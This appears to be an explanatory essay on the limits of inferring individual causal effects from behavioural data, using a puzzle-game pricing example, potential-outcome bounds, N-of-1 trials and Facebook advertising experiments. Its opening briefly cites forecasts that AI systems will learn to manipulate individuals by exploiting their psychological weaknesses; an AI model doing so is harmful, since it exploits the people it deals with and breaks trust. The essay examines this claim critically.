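# Limits of inferring individual causal levers from large behavioural datasets

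## The question and the concepts it needs

Companies, political campaigns and, increasingly, AI systems hold detailed records of what individual people do. An *individual lever* is an action they can take that reliably changes a particular person's behaviour or belief, and that affects other people differently. Whether large behavioural datasets can reveal such levers is a question in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions. The answer matters for advertising and consumer law, and for forecasts that AI systems will learn to manipulate people individually.

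For example, a company might run a free phone puzzle game that earns money by selling extra lives. It has four years of records on one user, Ana: every session, every failed level, every purchase, the time of day, and even her phone's battery level. Whenever she has the game open, it can show her a countdown offer, a note that her friends have bought lives, or a plain reminder. The company wants to know which prompt, at which moment, would make Ana spend money she would otherwise have kept.

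### Two views of what the records can reveal

The legal scholar Ryan Calo gave an early statement of the view that enough data will expose each person's weak points. His *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) starts from the work of Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who in 1999 described how firms profit from mental quirks that most people share, such as reading $9.99 as closer to nine dollars than to ten. Calo added that firms could now target the quirks of each consumer, because people increasingly shop through devices that keep a record of them, on screens that the firm designs, and the firm can choose when to approach. Calo imagined someone trying not to snack who gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop exactly when he is least likely to resist.

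Calo also proposed a way to find such moments. A firm models what a rational consumer would do in a given situation, searches millions of transactions for departures from the model, records the circumstances of the profitable ones, and waits for those circumstances to recur. Calo conceded that the first step is probably infeasible, because what is rational for a young investor may not be for an old one. The firm could instead model each consumer and record the circumstances whenever that consumer did something unexpected and profitable. If people pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut, for example, the firm can use that fact without understanding it.

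This is the weak point of the proposal. A firm can forecast jewellery sales without a theory, but to raise them it has to know whether something it can control, unlike power cuts, raises them. Calo also had experiments in mind. Firms already run A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to thousands of people at random. Calo also pointed to "persuasion profiling", a technique from Maurits Kaptein and colleagues, in which a system learns what sways a given consumer and changes the pitch to suit. For example, it can describe the same toothpaste as "best selling" to one shopper and available "while supplies last" to another. Calo treated searching old transactions and running experiments as parts of one trend, but they differ a great deal in what they can establish.

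This worry has persisted in both research and policy. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits a person's decision-making vulnerabilities. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) says AI can learn "our individual psychological weaknesses". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), personalisation is one of the practices that prompted the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act of November 2026.

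On the opposing view, no amount of such data supports the inference. The clearest statements of this view come from medicine. *We all have secret futures*, a blog post on the promise of personalised treatment, argues that nobody can observe what a treatment did for one patient, since that would require seeing the same patient untreated at the same time. It also argues that dividing the population into ever finer subgroups to get closer to the individual leaves fewer people in each one, so the error of each estimate grows. Its third point, that a doctor can't run a trial on a patient before treating them, applies less to the puzzle game, which can prompt Ana again next week, but the first two apply to her in full.

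### Potential outcomes and effects

Both views are easier to judge with some notation, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out in its standard form. On any occasion, say nine o'clock on a Tuesday evening, Ana has two *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is what she would spend if the game showed her the countdown, and Y(0) is what she would spend if it did not. The *individual treatment effect*, or ITE, is the difference:

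ITE = Y(1) − Y(0)

The company can observe what Ana spends on a given day with the countdown prompt or without it, but not both. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Comparing her spending before and after the prompt doesn't solve it. If she spent nothing on Monday and five euros on Tuesday after seeing the countdown, the company still doesn't know what she would have spent on Tuesday without it.

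Holland described two ways round the problem. One is to assume that things stay the same. A person who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on is confident that the switch caused it, because they assume that the room would otherwise have stayed dark and that earlier flicks don't affect the lamp. The other is to estimate the *average effect* over many people instead of the effect on one. The company can do this by *randomisation*, flipping a coin for each user and showing the countdown to those who get heads. Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average in everything, recorded or not, so the difference in their spending estimates the average effect of the countdown.

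Without the coin flip, the comparison can badly misstate the countdown's effect. Suppose the game shows the countdown mainly to people who have just opened its shop page, and that 12 per cent of them buy, against 4 per cent of everyone else. If 11 per cent of the first group would have bought anyway, only one point of the eight-point gap is the countdown's effect. The other seven are due to *confounding*, meaning that a common cause, here the intention to buy, led to both the countdown and the purchase. Real marketing records show the same pattern. Rubin and Waterman (2006), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Marketing Interventions Using Propensity Score Methodology*, examined a drug company's database of about 250,000 doctors and found that those visited by sales representatives had already been writing about 50 per cent more prescriptions than those not visited.

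An average, however well estimated, may say little about Ana. If people really do respond differently to the same prompt, which is what *heterogeneity* means, then for any one of them the average may be, in Holland's words, "irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it". The usual remedy is the *conditional average treatment effect*, or CATE, the average effect among people who share the same recorded characteristics x:

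CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where E stands for the average. For Ana this might be the effect among women in their thirties who play daily and have bought lives before. Many papers call such a figure an individual effect, and Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, shows how far apart the two can be. In one of Vegetabile's examples the effect on each person is 1 + x + z, where x is on record and z is not. The recorded x has a standard deviation of 1, the unrecorded z one of 3, and if the correlation between them is −1/3, z exactly cancels the influence of x on the average. Every group then has a CATE of 1. The individual effects nevertheless spread around 1 with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so roughly 36 per cent of people respond in the opposite direction to the one their group's figure suggests.

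"The effect on Ana" is itself ambiguous. In *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) distinguish the effect on one person on one occasion from that person's own average over many occasions. In their model, the CATE reflects only what is recorded about Ana. Her own average also reflects stable facts that aren't recorded, such as that she is saving for a flat. The effect on a single evening also reflects temporary circumstances, such as a bad day at work, and chance. These quantities can even differ in sign. An individual lever has to have an effect in Ana's own average, since a prompt that happened to work on one evening isn't reliable.

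That average can also change because of *nonstationarity*, which is change over time in how a person responds. Ana may fall for the countdown in January but ignore it by June because she has noticed that the clock always restarts. The prompt itself may cause the change, and then the assumption that made the light switch an easy case no longer holds.

### Predicting a person and predicting a response

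Much of the disagreement about what companies "know" comes from confusing three kinds of prediction. A system can predict a trait, as when the retailer Target, in Calo's account, worked out from purchase histories which of its customers were pregnant. It can predict behaviour, such as whether Ana will buy lives this week. Or it can predict a response, such as how much more likely the countdown makes her to buy. Most of what platforms are known to predict is traits and behaviour. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) lists purchases, engagement, voting intentions, pregnancy, and churn (the loss of a customer). The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica offered campaigns personality profiles of voters, which describe traits, as though they also predicted responses.

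Made-up figures for the puzzle game show how behaviour and response come apart.

| User and moment | Chance of buying without the prompt | Chance of buying with the prompt | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Friday evening | 96% | 96% | 0 points |
| Chloe, Friday evening | 40% | 31% | −9 points |
| Ben, Friday evening | 30% | 42% | +12 points |
| Ana, Tuesday lunchtime | 3% | 9% | +6 points |

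Ana buys lives almost every Friday evening, so a model that predicts purchases correctly puts her Friday evenings at the top of its list, but the countdown has no effect on her then. Chloe comes second on predicted purchases, and the countdown annoys her so much that she buys less. If the countdown ever sways Ana, it does so at Tuesday lunchtime, which is at the bottom of the list. Rubin and Waterman make the same point with two imaginary doctors. Doctor A writes 15 prescriptions whether or not a sales representative visits, while a visit raises Doctor B's prescriptions from one to five. A sales force that chooses doctors by prescription volume would visit Doctor A, although the visit would add no prescriptions.

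The table also includes information the company does not have. No log contains the last column, and for any one occasion a log records only whether a purchase occurred under the condition that applied.

*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) points out that predictions of how people will behave can still stand in for estimates of how they will respond to an intervention when the two are correlated. How often they are is an empirical question. In a field experiment with over 53,000 students, *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) found that targeting reminders at those least likely to apply for financial aid was a poor use of them.

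### Three sizes of "big data"

A dataset about people can be large because it covers many people, records many variables per person, or measures each person on many occasions. Having more of one does not make up for having too little of another.

Averages become more precise as more people are included. This matters because advertising effects are often small. *The Amenability Framework* (2025) cites a figure of 200 or 300 people influenced out of every 100,000, or about a quarter of a percentage point. If users of the puzzle game buy on 5 per cent of occasions, a randomised test with a million users in each group estimates the average effect with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 0.03 points. An effect of a quarter of a point would stand out clearly, but this precision applies only to the average effect.

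More variables per person let the company compare Ana with people who resemble her more closely, and reduce confounding if they include the common cause. But close matches quickly become rare as variables are added. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics divide users into just over a million groups, so a game with 50 million users has an average of about 48 people in each. Thirty characteristics give more than a billion groups, or about twenty for every user. Rubin and Waterman had this problem with their doctors, and wrote that the pressure to collect many background variables "makes it essentially impossible to find exact clones for anyone".

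Of the three, only repeated occasions bear directly on Ana's own average, and the company has far fewer useful ones than you might expect from its four years of logs. An occasion helps only if the game could have either shown her the prompt or not. If there have been sixty such occasions, with the countdown randomly assigned to half, the same 5 per cent purchase rate gives a standard error for Ana alone of about 5.6 points, treating the occasions as independent. That is more than twenty times the typical advertising effect. Reducing it to a tenth of a point would take about 190,000 occasions, or about 520 years at one a day.

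Ana may not be typical. An average effect of a quarter of a percentage point could come from a tiny effect on everyone or a decisive effect on one person in 400. If the countdown raised Ana's chance of buying by 30 points, sixty occasions would probably be enough to notice. The case for individual levers therefore depends heavily on how many people respond strongly and consistently, which the average doesn't reveal.

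### The steps from records to a lever

To find a lever for Ana, a system has to get through all of the following.

1. **People must differ in their response.** If the countdown raises everyone's chance of buying by the same amount, there is no individual lever to find, and the best *generic message*, the single best prompt used on everyone, is already the best prompt for her.
2. **The system must separate the effect of the prompt from confounding.** A coin flip does this. A search through old logs does it only if the common causes are in the logs.
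3. **It must get from groups to Ana.** Either it tries the prompt on her many times, or it borrows from people who look like her on record and accepts that something off the record may set her apart.
4. **It must choose among many candidates.** Five prompts at any hour of the week make 840 combinations. Ana's sixty occasions can't cover them, and whichever combination has the best record so far owes part of it to luck.
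5. **The lever must still work when the system next uses it.** By then Ana may have changed, possibly because of the earlier attempts.
6. **Choosing for Ana must beat the generic message.** The extra effect is the *targeting gain*. If the best prompt for everyone raises her chance of buying by five points and the one chosen for her raises it by six, the gain is one point, however much the company had to learn about her to get it.

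## What even a perfect experiment cannot show about one person

Suppose the puzzle-game company runs a flawless experiment with as many users as it likes. A coin flip decides who sees the countdown offer during one week, and the logs capture every purchase. That week, 30 per cent of users buy lives without the countdown and 35 per cent buy them with it. The company now knows that the average effect is exactly five percentage points, but it still doesn't know how many people the countdown influenced or whether it deterred anyone from buying.

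### One result, many possible populations

The control group shows how often people buy unprompted and the treatment group how often they buy when prompted, but nobody shows both, so the company can't tell which behaviours go together in the same person. Let t be the share of users who would buy either way. The other shares follow from it:

| | Would buy without the countdown | Would not buy without it | Total |
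|---|---|---|---|
| Would buy with the countdown | t (buys either way) | 35% − t (won over) | 35% |
| Would not buy with it | 30% − t (put off) | 35% + t (buys in neither case) | 65% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

The experiment determines the totals but not t. Since no share can be negative, t lies between 0 and 30 per cent. If t is 30 per cent, the countdown wins over 5 per cent of users and puts off nobody. If t is zero, it wins over 35 per cent and puts off 30 per cent. The average effect is 5 percentage points in both cases.

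These limits are an instance of the *Fréchet bounds*. If one event has probability a and another has probability b, then

max{0, a + b − 1} ≤ P(both) ≤ min{a, b}

The probability of the overlap can't be larger than that of the less likely event, and if the two events' probabilities add up to more than 1, the overlap must be at least the excess. With a = 0.30 and b = 0.35, the overlap is between 0 and 0.30. A better analysis of the same data can't narrow this range, because each value in it is true of some possible population that would have produced the same results. *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) proves a similar result for finite groups of people.

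The value of knowing each user's type is just as uncertain. With that knowledge, the company would prompt the people the countdown wins over and leave alone the people it puts off. Then 65% − t of users would buy, which is somewhere between 35%, the share the company already gets by prompting everyone, and 65%. Knowing every user's type could therefore add at most the share of users the countdown puts off, which could be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points.

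Measuring how much people spend, instead of whether they buy, doesn't remove the problem. Suppose spending in both groups is spread evenly between 0 and 10 euros. The countdown may have affected nobody, or it may have led 99 per cent of users to spend ten cents more and the top 1 per cent to spend 9.90 euros less, which produces the same even spread. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, work out the general limits for such cases, a problem that goes back to Andrey Kolmogorov.

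*Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) shows that the two distributions do determine how outcomes pair up if we also assume that every user keeps the same rank under both conditions, so that the biggest spender without the countdown is also the biggest spender with it. In the yes-or-no example, this means assuming that the countdown puts nobody off. But the company wanted to find out whether it puts anyone off, and the assumption is hard to justify for a prompt that pressures people.

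### What follows for a single user

For a yes-or-no outcome, a user's ITE is +1 if the countdown causes them to respond, −1 if it stops them from responding and 0 if it makes no difference. A valid 95 per cent prediction interval for one user drawn from such an experiment must contain that user's ITE with at least 95 per cent probability, whatever the true pairing of outcomes. Zhang and Richardson (2025) prove in *Individual Treatment Effect* that if the response rates in both groups lie between 5 and 95 per cent, the only valid interval runs from −1 to 1, which covers every possible effect.

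In the countdown example, an interval that left out −1 would miss everyone the countdown puts off, who may be 30 per cent of users, and one that left out +1 would miss everyone it wins over, possibly 35 per cent. Adding more users to the experiment does not make the interval any narrower.

The result is less restrictive for rare outcomes. If 1 per cent of people buy without an advert and 1.25 per cent with it, at most 2.25 per cent can have responded to it in either direction, so "no effect" is a valid prediction for any one person. Many advertising campaigns are in this range. But predicting that the advert will not affect Ana does not help identify what would change her behaviour.

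### How far personal data narrow the range

The company also knows a good deal about each user. It can apply the Fréchet bounds separately to people who share the same recorded characteristics x, and then average over the groups. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that this gives the tightest possible limits on the share of people a treatment harms. Write p₀(x) and p₁(x) for a group's purchase rates without and with the countdown. Then the share of users it puts off is

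at least the average of max{0, p₀(x) − p₁(x)}, and

at most the average of min{p₀(x), 1 − p₁(x)}.

How much this helps depends on the characteristic. The table splits the same users into two equal groups in three invented ways. In every split, the two groups together average 30 per cent without the countdown and 35 per cent with it.

| Users split by | Group A, without → with | Group B, without → with | Share put off |
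|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% → 35% | 30% → 35% | 0–30% |
| Age | 20% → 25% | 40% → 45% | 0–30% |
| Past purchases | 2% → 4% | 58% → 66% | 0–18% |
| Usual time of play | 10% → 40% | 50% → 30% | 10–30% |

Age doesn't narrow the range, even though group B is about twice as likely to buy. Past purchases lower the upper limit because hardly anyone in group A ever buys, so the countdown can put off hardly anyone there. Time of play raises the lower limit because the countdown's average effect in group B is negative, so it must put off some people there. According to *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023), a characteristic narrows the range only if the average effect is positive in some groups and negative in others, or if the two purchase rates add up to more than 100 per cent in some groups and less in others.

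Kallus shows that the range shrinks to a single figure only if the data predict with certainty what people in practically every group would do under at least one of the two conditions. In a simulation, as Kallus made seven characteristics steadily more predictive of the outcome, the range for the share harmed narrowed from 0–50 per cent to exactly 25 per cent. Real characteristics narrowed the range less when Kallus reanalysed a French experiment that had assigned unemployed people to standard benefits, publicly run job counselling or privately run counselling, and recorded who found work within six months. The characteristics were "somewhat uninformative", but they raised some lower limits above zero. For instance, a switch from private to public counselling slightly improved the average, but it must have left some people, whom Kallus could not identify, without a job they would otherwise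 have found.

If the company knew for certain that Ana never buys unprompted on a Tuesday lunchtime, it could conclude that any purchase she made then after seeing a countdown was caused by the countdown. This is the best case for detailed behavioural records, and it requires predicting almost perfectly what she does when left alone.

### What people's own choices add

In *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), Scott Mueller and the computer scientist Judea Pearl argue that researchers can learn more about individuals by combining experimental results with data they usually distrust, on what happens when people choose for themselves. They imagine a drug for a deadly disease. In a randomised trial, 49 per cent of patients survive with the drug and 21 per cent without it, with almost no difference between men and women. Once the drug is on sale, 70 per cent of each sex choose to take it. Among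 men, 70 per cent of those who take it survive, as do 70 per cent of those who don't. Among women, 27 per cent of those who take it survive, compared with 70 per cent of those who don't.

In a group of 100 men, 70 choose the drug and 49 of them survive, while 30 avoid it and 21 of them survive. The trial implies that 49 would survive if all 100 took the drug. The men who choose it already account for all 49, so every man who avoids it would die if he took it, including the 21 who survive without it. The trial also implies that 21 would survive if nobody took the drug. The men who avoid it account for all 21, so every man who chooses it would die without it. The drug therefore saves 49 men in 100 and kills 21. The same reasoning for women gives 28 in 100 saved and none killed. The trial alone could not reveal this difference between the sexes, and it showed only that the drug saves between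 28 and 49 per cent of men.

The calculation assumes that the men in the trial and the men in the survey come from the same population. It also assumes that a man's outcome with the drug is the same whether he chose it or a researcher assigned it to him. Mueller and Pearl call this *consistency* and acknowledge that clinicians rarely rely on it, because taking part in a study creates fears and expectations. The assumption is even harder to accept for persuasion, because a countdown that Ana went looking for may affect her differently from one that interrupts her game.

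The example also depends on its exact numbers. If 71 per cent of the drug-taking men had survived instead of 70, they alone would have made up 49.7 survivors per hundred men, more than the trial results allow, and the assumptions would have been false. Other figures usually give only a range. With another set of survey results, Dawid and Senn find that the share saved lies between 28 and 40 per cent and the share killed between 0 and 12 per cent.

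Dawid and Senn call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided". Their main objection is that a doctor doesn't need it. The doctor should give the treatment with the better expected outcome for patients like this one, which the CATE identifies. If every man takes the drug, 49 per cent survive. The drug saves 49 per cent of men and kills 21 per cent, so a doctor who gave each man killed three times the weight of each man saved would withhold it, since three times 21 is more than 49. Only 21 per cent would then survive.

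Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to “Perspectives on ‘harm’ in personalized medicine”*, trace Mueller and Pearl's finding to a characteristic that the trial never recorded, which is whether each man would have chosen the drug. The drug raises survival by 70 percentage points among men who want it and lowers it by the same amount among men who don't. Those are ordinary group averages, and a doctor can use them by asking the patient what he wants. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, under Mueller and Pearl's own assumptions, comparing such groups detects harm in exactly the cases where the counterfactual method does.

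The two camps also disagree about whether a person has a fixed pair of outcomes. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, compare a revolver that kills one time in six with one that kills one time in seven. If the two outcomes are independent, switching to the safer gun "saves" 6 players in 42 and "kills" 5. Anyone who weighs a death caused twice as heavily as a life saved would keep the more dangerous gun, which is absurd. But if the same odds described two snakebite antidotes, each of which fails in people with a different genetic condition, particular people really would die because of the switch, and reluctance to switch would make sense. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend such reluctance as logically coherent. They accept that an experiment generally can't supply the figures needed to act on it, because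 these depend on how often each pair of outcomes occurs in the same person.

Dawid and Senn are right about a company that only wants to sell more lives, because it can pick the prompt with the best average result among people like Ana and profit from it without learning how she responds. The limits on individual inference therefore don't protect her from effective targeting. But they undercut a company's claim to have found her personal lever, and they matter to a regulator who wants to know how many people a prompt harms.

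### Treating the same person again

The difference between roulette and snakebite matters for levers too. Suppose every user of the game has a 30 per cent chance of buying in any week without the countdown and a 35 per cent chance with it. If the two outcomes are independent, 24.5 per cent of users in a given week would buy only with the countdown and 19.5 per cent only without it, yet there is no individual lever to find. A population of fixed types, in which the same people respond in the same way every week, could produce identical results. One week's experiment can't distinguish these populations, but repeating it on the same users can, because fixed types would behave the same way each time.

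This is the idea behind the *N-of-1 trial*, an experiment on one person in which treatments alternate over repeated periods. Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*, spell out when it works. In their simplest model the outcome on occasion k is

Yₖ = f(Aₖ, U, εₖ)

where Aₖ is the treatment on that occasion, U is everything lasting about the person, and εₖ is whatever happens to be going on at the time. If the model holds, Ana's average spending on occasions with the countdown, minus her average on occasions without it, is an unbiased estimate of her own average effect. It doesn't give the effect on any single evening. For that, passing circumstances would have to make no difference, and Ana would have to do exactly the same thing every time she saw the same prompt.

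The model requires a stable response, meaning that f doesn't change and the passing circumstances are independent draws from the same distribution each time. It also requires that earlier treatments have no effect on later responses, which is why the formula contains today's treatment but not yesterday's. Randomising the order doesn't guarantee either condition. The company could check whether Ana's spending drifts over time under the same prompt, but Piccininni and colleagues warn that such a test can easily miss a real change.

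Medical researchers often have grounds for accepting both. N-of-1 trials suit chronic conditions that fluctuate little, and drugs that act and wear off quickly. In a trial of whether alcohol triggers an irregular heartbeat, *Instrumental Variable Approach to Estimating Individual Causal Effects in N-of-1 Trials* (2023) limits any lingering effect to one day, because the body usually clears alcohol within 12 hours. Nobody knows how long a sales pitch takes to wear off, and one that succeeds in changing Ana's mind for good never does. Piccininni and colleagues give the extreme case of two vaccines that each confer lifelong immunity. Once a person has had the first, nothing can reveal what the second would have done.

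Piccininni and colleagues show that the trial can still work despite some lingering effects if the researcher measures whatever carries the effect forward, the rules linking one occasion to the next stay the same, and the schedule includes two consecutive occasions with the treatment and two consecutive occasions without it. A prompt's effect might carry forward through Ana's irritation or her suspicion that the clock is fake, and the game records neither.

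Repetition is also possible only when a decision recurs. Ana can buy lives every week, but she votes in a particular election once, and she may choose a university or sell her parents' house only once in her life. A campaign that wants to know whether a message would change her vote has one chance to test it, and she either sees the message or doesn't. The campaign has to infer her response from her behaviour in other situations or from other people.

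## Confounding in records of what people saw and did

Most of the data a company holds on Ana comes from ordinary use, where nobody randomly assigned which adverts she saw or which nights she stayed up playing. Analysts hope that enough detail about each person will make up for the lack of randomisation. Researchers can test this at Facebook by comparing estimates from its detailed logs with the results of randomised experiments on the same adverts.

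### How a log comes about

Suppose the puzzle-game company advertises on Facebook. Whenever a user loads a page, an automatic auction decides which advert they see. The winner depends on each advertiser's bid, how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, and the quality of the advert. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) identifies three ways this process links seeing an advert to buying the product, even if the advert has no effect.

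People have to be online to see an advert, and those who are online a lot also buy more online. Someone on holiday may neither see the advert nor visit the shop. As a campaign runs, the delivery system learns which kinds of user buy and gives more weight to bids for them, so the advert goes mostly to people who were likely to buy anyway. Rival advertisers also affect who sees the advert. If another firm bids heavily for mothers that week, fewer mothers see the game's advert, so the people who see it differ from those who don't.

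These links usually make advertising look more effective than it is, but they can also make it look less effective. For example, a campaign set to maximise clicks may reach people who click on many adverts but buy little.

Confounding gets worse as a platform forecasts purchases more accurately, because the people who see an advert then differ more from the people who don't.

### Confounding within one person

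Comparing Ana only with herself removes confounding by her age, income and general impulsiveness, because these are the same on both sides of the comparison. In simulations, *Within-Person Variability Score-Based Causal Inference* (2020) finds that estimates can be severely biased if analysts don't account properly for such stable traits. But the comparison doesn't remove confounding by causes that change from one night to the next.

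Suppose that low mood makes Ana both scroll late into the night and spend money, while the scrolling itself has no effect on her spending. Over 300 nights, the figures might be:

| | Nights she scrolls late | Purchases on those nights | Other nights | Purchases on those nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Ordinary mood | 40 | 2 (5%) | 160 | 8 (5%) |
| All nights | 120 | 18 (15%) | 180 | 12 (7%) |

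A notification that kept Ana scrolling late on an ordinary night would leave her chance of buying at 5 per cent. But the company's log contains only the bottom row, where she is more than twice as likely to buy on nights when she scrolls late, so the company might conclude that keeping her up would make her spend. With ten times as many nights of data, it would be more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

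The example is invented, and the real links between phones and mood are less consistent. *Smartphone use in a large US adult population* reports that people who used non-social apps more than other people did had lower moods, but that people had better moods in weeks when they used these apps more than usual. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* followed students for 12 weeks and found differences between heavier and lighter users, but mostly no link between a student's weeks of heavier use and their mood. In *Real-world adolescent smartphone use is associated with improvements in mood*, adolescents rated their mood higher while using their phones than just before. Phone use may have improved their mood, or they may have picked up their phones when they felt low and would have recovered anyway.

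There is some direct evidence that hidden causes of this kind distort conclusions about individuals. *Proximal Causal Inference for Time Series from N-of-1 Mobile Device Data* (2026) reanalyses several years of phone data from people with bipolar disorder to study how texting affects their mood. It adjusts for unrecorded causes through *proxies*, which are recorded variables that those causes also influence. The adjustment shrank text-messaging effects reported in earlier work and changed the conclusions about individual patients. However, the method depends on suitable proxies, and researchers have to work out for themselves which variables in a phone log qualify.

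### Adjusting for what is on record

If the game recorded Ana's mood, the company could compare low nights with low nights and ordinary nights with ordinary nights. The false effect would disappear, as the first two rows of the table show. All adjustment for recorded variables follows this idea, and it rests on two assumptions. Let W be 1 if a person saw the advert and 0 if not, and let X be everything on record about them. The first assumption is *unconfoundedness*:

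(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ W | X

In words, among people with the same record, who saw the advert is unrelated to how they would have behaved with or without it. The other is *overlap*:

0 < P(W = 1 | X) < 1

This means that for any given record, a person could have either seen the advert or missed it.

The log alone can't show whether unconfoundedness holds, because a cause that would violate it is missing from the log. *Investigating Causality in Human Behavior from Smartphone Sensor Data* (2015) studied how students' activities affect their stress. Workload probably influences both, but phone sensors can't measure it, so the study adjusted for deadlines and for time spent at home and at university. Any part of workload that these measures miss still distorts the result.

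With thousands of variables, nobody has an exact match. *Propensity score matching* deals with this by reducing each record to one number, the probability that a person with that record would see the advert. If Ana and Ben both had a 70 per cent chance and only Ana saw it, Ben's behaviour can stand in for what Ana would have done without it. If the two assumptions hold, matching on this number removes the confounding. A simple version sorts users into bands one percentage point wide, compares the purchase rates of those who did and didn't see the advert within each band, and averages the differences.

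*Double machine learning* uses two predictive models. One predicts from the record whether a person will see the advert, and the other predicts whether they will buy. The analyst then works with whatever the models failed to predict. If Ana had a 70 per cent chance of seeing the advert and did see it, her leftover exposure is 0.3. If she had a 10 per cent chance of buying and did buy, her leftover purchase is 0.9. In the simplest version of the method,

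effect = average of (leftover exposure × leftover purchase) ÷ average of (leftover exposure)²

The analyst calculates each person's leftovers with models trained on other people, since a model that had memorised Ana's purchases would leave nothing over.

Neither method can correct for a cause that isn't recorded. Suppose a friend tells Ana about the game's new levels, and she spends the evening online looking for tips. This makes her more likely than the models predict to see the advert, and also more likely to buy lives. Double machine learning then counts the friend's influence as an effect of the advert.

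The two assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. A record that includes every common cause may predict almost perfectly who sees the advert, so hardly anyone who missed it is comparable to those who saw it. Adjustment therefore relies on chance events that affect who sees the advert, such as an advertiser's daily budget running out just before Ana logs on.

### What 663 experiments found

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested both methods on 663 Facebook advertising experiments in the United States that began between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment covered about 7.3 million users. In each experiment, Facebook randomly barred part of the target audience from seeing the advert. When the advert won an auction for one of these users, Facebook showed them the runner-up instead. This design gave a reliable measure of the advert's effect on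 the people who saw it.

To imitate a company that has only logs, the researchers then set the control group aside. Among the remaining users, they compared those who saw the advert with those who didn't, and used the two methods to adjust for differences between them. They had over 5,000 variables for each user, including age, number of friends, recent activity, interests, and past dealings with the advertiser. They also had Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to respond, which is one of the main factors in the auction. They believed few companies had better data.

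They reported results as *lift*, the percentage increase in an outcome among people who saw the advert. If 100 of them would have bought anyway and 105 did, the lift is 5 per cent. The median lifts were:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
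| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better than matching, and in more than half the comparisons it removed at least half of the bias. But in roughly one in five it did worse than no adjustment. In three-quarters of the comparisons, its estimate differed from the experimental result by more than chance would explain. The errors were also too irregular for one standard correction to fix. For final steps where the true lift was around 4 per cent, the middle half of its estimates ran from −62 to +41 per cent.

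Gordon and colleagues think this is more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". They recorded most user characteristics on the Sunday before a campaign began, whereas Facebook updates its predictions for every auction. To work out why one person saw an advert and another didn't, an analyst would need to know how likely the advert was to enter each auction, to win it and to appear on the screen. Platforms typically don't keep these data because of their volume. Facebook alone probably runs billions of auctions a day, each involving hundreds of data points.

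Two other findings support the diagnosis. In their earlier study of 15 experiments, Gordon and colleagues simulated the missing variable that would remove the bias. For some campaigns, it would have had to explain more than all the recorded variables combined, so a slightly better model of the same data was unlikely to be enough. In a 2021 study that *Close Enough?* cites, Tunuguntla built a separate bidding system, kept the data on every bid, and accurately recovered the result of an experiment.

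A platform could address this confounding for its own actions by storing every input its algorithm receives, since only those inputs can influence the algorithm's choices. It would still need some accidental variation in those choices to compare, and it may be easier to randomise some of them deliberately. But storing more inputs does much less to explain what Ana does of her own accord. When she opens the game and how long she scrolls may depend on moods and conversations that the platform never records.

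### What follows for individual effects

All the figures in this comparison are averages, so they don't directly measure how wrong the methods would be about a particular person. They do set a minimum. If eᵢ is the error in the estimated effect on person i, then

|average of eᵢ| ≤ average of |eᵢ|

If an advert raises the chance of buying by one percentage point on average, but the average estimated from the log is five points, the errors in the individual estimates must average at least four points in size. They could be much larger, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. For the same reason, a correct average wouldn't show that the individual estimates were accurate.

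The log seems to overstate some people's response to an advert more than others'. If it overstated everyone's response by the same amount, the company could still tell that Ana responds more than Ben, and finding a lever requires only such differences. But Gordon and colleagues found larger errors in campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, and in campaigns where more people would have bought without the advert. This evidence compares campaigns, not people, but the likely reason applies to people too: the more someone was going to buy anyway, the more purchases an analyst using the log can wrongly credit to the advert. An analyst searching such a log for levers would tend to pick out loyal customers and mistake their loyalty for persuadability.

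### When the platform chooses who sees each advert

Even an experiment can give confounded results if an algorithm decides who sees what. Facebook, Google and others offer advertisers A/B tests to compare two adverts. Facebook's tool randomly makes half the audience eligible for advert A and half for advert B. Within each half, the delivery algorithm then tries to show the advert to the people most likely to respond to it. The two adverts therefore reach different kinds of people, which is called *divergent delivery*.

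Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, encountered this confounding while helping the City of Detroit recruit staff. They tested 14 adverts on Facebook and Instagram with the same target audience. Women made up 52.2 per cent of the people who saw adverts for a domestic violence officer, but 47.4 per cent of those who saw adverts for a patrol officer. That gap is small, and analysts could correct for gender because Facebook reports it, but not for the many unreported characteristics that its algorithm also uses to decide who sees each advert.

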